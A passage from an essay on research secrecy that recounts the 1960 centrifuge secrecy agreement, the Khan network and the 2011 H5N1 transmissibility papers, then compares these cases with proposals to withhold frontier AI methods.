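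By 1960 American officials had become alarmed. Union Carbide, the contractor that ran Oak Ridge's laboratory, concluded in a study that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. The plant would need about four megawatts of electricity, while a gaseous diffusion plant would need hundreds or more. Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could produce bomb material in about five years, and that a country with little industry could do so in about eight with outside help. According to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), the US Atomic Energy Commission believed the technology was within reach of 20 countries.

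The leading foreign research on gas centrifuges was in West Germany and the Netherlands, so American secrecy alone would have achieved little. Both countries seemed unwilling to classify their work, so in April the Atomic Energy Commission considered working jointly with them, or even declassifying its own research, according to its *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960).

In July an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London. To the team's surprise, the West Germans were receptive. They had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and worried that secret uranium research would look like a bomb program. German law also prevented Bonn from classifying research that the British or Dutch left unclassified, so each government needed the others to act.

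The four governments reached an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement". The Americans shared a guide to what should be secret, including plant designs and any new centrifuge with a rim speed of 400 metres a second or more. The British pointed out that someone could probably use earlier, already published work to make bomb material, though not economically. The Americans replied that practical know-how had not yet been released and might be the key.

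The governments had wanted to draw less attention to the centrifuge, but their attempt to hide it publicized its importance. News of the talks soon leaked to a trade magazine, *Nucleonics Week*, and on 11 October 1960 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make bombs. The West German government had to hold a press conference, where it confirmed that it was classifying the work and blamed the Americans for suggesting it.

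Secrecy also hindered commercial development. General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop centrifuges openly. Wilhelm Groth, who led centrifuge research in Bonn, said that state secrecy would discourage research and investment, though he accepted that it might slightly slow the spread of the bomb. Groth had also seen the risk of publishing. In 1939, after the French paper came out, he was one of the scientists who wrote to the German War Office about fission.

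The agreement kept the number of people with access small for a while. By the end of 1966, only about 500 to 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons. Yet an official review around January 1967 couldn't rule out a country making "significant progress" from unclassified work.

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together, through the partnership that became Urenco. They pooled their knowledge and brought in more companies to make parts. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. The secrecy agreement was about 15 years old by then and stayed in effect after the theft. In late 1979 officials from the three governments were still revising their security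 rules, according to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023).

Pakistan needed more than the designs to build a bomb. Khan also built secret networks to buy the equipment, and Pakistan had other sources of information. His organisation later sold on the technology, which Wood and colleagues trace from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Burr notes a disagreement about how much this helped Iran. One historian thinks it gave Iran a head start, but Kemp argues that Iran would have done better with simpler Zippe-type machines than with the advanced Dutch designs it bought.

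Kemp's wider research suggests that secrecy is an unreliable way to stop states from building centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied how 20 countries developed them (21 programs, according to Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). He concludes that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and make enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. According to MIT News, Kemp also found that today's controls would not have stopped the programs he studied.

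In his LobeLog article *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins praises the research but doubts that one article will settle an argument that has run since 1945. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so something has held the others back. Kemp thinks governments should try harder to change what states want. If he is right, the centrifuges that the 1960 agreement kept secret were mostly better than a country needed to make a bomb.

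### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams, and supporters of the research hoped it would show which mutations to watch for in the wild.

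Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September. In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not compel the journals to do this. They held the papers but wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

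On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research. They extended it, and it lasted about a year. The pause applied to new experiments, not to the results they already had.

Nobody found a practical way to share the details selectively. Someone would have had to decide which foreign scientists deserved access, vet them, and stop them from passing on information short enough to fit in an email. Sending the unpublished details abroad might also have required an American export licence.

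Countries with bird flu outbreaks had a particularly good claim to the results. Fouchier had started with a strain from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing virus samples in 2007 because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. In May 2011, members of the World Health Organization had agreed that countries sharing samples should get better access to vaccines and other benefits. Denying those countries the research a few months later would have looked like breaking that agreement.

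A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence, then granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

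The dispute delayed the papers by about half a year and interrupted research that might have helped with surveillance. It also made the papers famous. By the end of 2011, newspapers had reported that laboratories had made H5N1 spread between mammals, so other virologists knew the experiment would work. In 2013, a team in Harbin reported related results in guinea pigs.

### Comparing the cases with frontier AI

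| | Fission | Centrifuge | Bird flu | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | Two for the key experiment in early 1939 | About 20 countries, by a 1960 estimate | At least three laboratories | A few companies for the largest models; thousands of teams for small experiments |
| Practical skill | High | High for advanced machines, lower for basic ones | High, but common in flu laboratories | High for large training runs, lower for many methods |
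| Physical bottleneck | Uranium and huge plants | Weak | Weak | Chips for large runs; almost none for small experiments |
| Offered to outsiders | Nothing | Little at first; civilian nuclear help later | No workable access | Nothing agreed |

Keeping fission secrets gained time partly because a country needed much more than the secrets to build a bomb. When Stalin ordered a crash program in August 1945, Soviet scientists already had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Fuchs. They still had to check everything, and they tested their first bomb four years later. By 1951 the program involved more than 600,000 people, according to figures Holloway gives in the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview. Uranium was so scarce in the Soviet Union that, according to the program's scientific director, finding a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany saved a year on the first Soviet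 reactor.

A lack of chips could slow a covert AI project in a similar way. Advanced chips may also be easier to control than uranium, because a state can't mine them, though it can smuggle them. An American general claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union found large deposits once it searched seriously.

The fission case gives less reason for optimism about cooperation. The physicists feared Hitler and left his scientists out of the arrangement. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier. The United States and China would have to agree in peacetime, while each suspected the other of cheating.

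AI researchers are also less likely to repeat the German mistake with carbon. The Germans made one bad measurement and had no published figure to compare it with. An AI team can usually test a training method on a small model and repeat the test. Since AI improves through many separate methods, withholding any one of them is unlikely to mislead a covert project for years.

The centrifuge is the closest parallel to AI. Governments asked companies and universities to keep secret a technology with large civilian uses when much of the basic work was already public. A small team could make progress with modest equipment. An Oak Ridge chemist wrote in 1961 that the chances of finding a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant were "very poor", and inspectors would have the same trouble finding a few hidden AI chips.

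But the 1960s centrifuge design can still make uranium for a bomb, so later improvements gave a state little that it needed. A covert AI project might need many improvements to reach a dangerous capability, and each one that the parties withheld could slow it down. Kemp's findings therefore count less against withholding AI methods until published methods and downloadable models are enough to reach that capability, after which they would count heavily.

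Some valuable results in bird flu research, as in AI, can be described briefly, and many outsiders have a legitimate use for them. But the American government had much more influence over the flu researchers than it has over leading AI companies. It paid for the flu work, and the researchers wanted to publish in two journals that were willing to wait. Leading AI companies pay for their own research and can post it online without asking an editor. Readers of the flu papers also still needed a laboratory and the skill to make the virus, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights already has the model.

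Each group also wanted something different in return for not publishing. Szilard thought young physicists should get extra pay for giving up publications, and Breit offered dated credit later. A memo that the National Security Archive has published recommended offering West Germany and the Netherlands full cooperation on centrifuges, because their work was at least as good as America's. An AI agreement could easily give academics a sealed record of who discovered what, and when. A South Korean company that lost access to published methods would want something more useful, such as chips or the right to run the best models.
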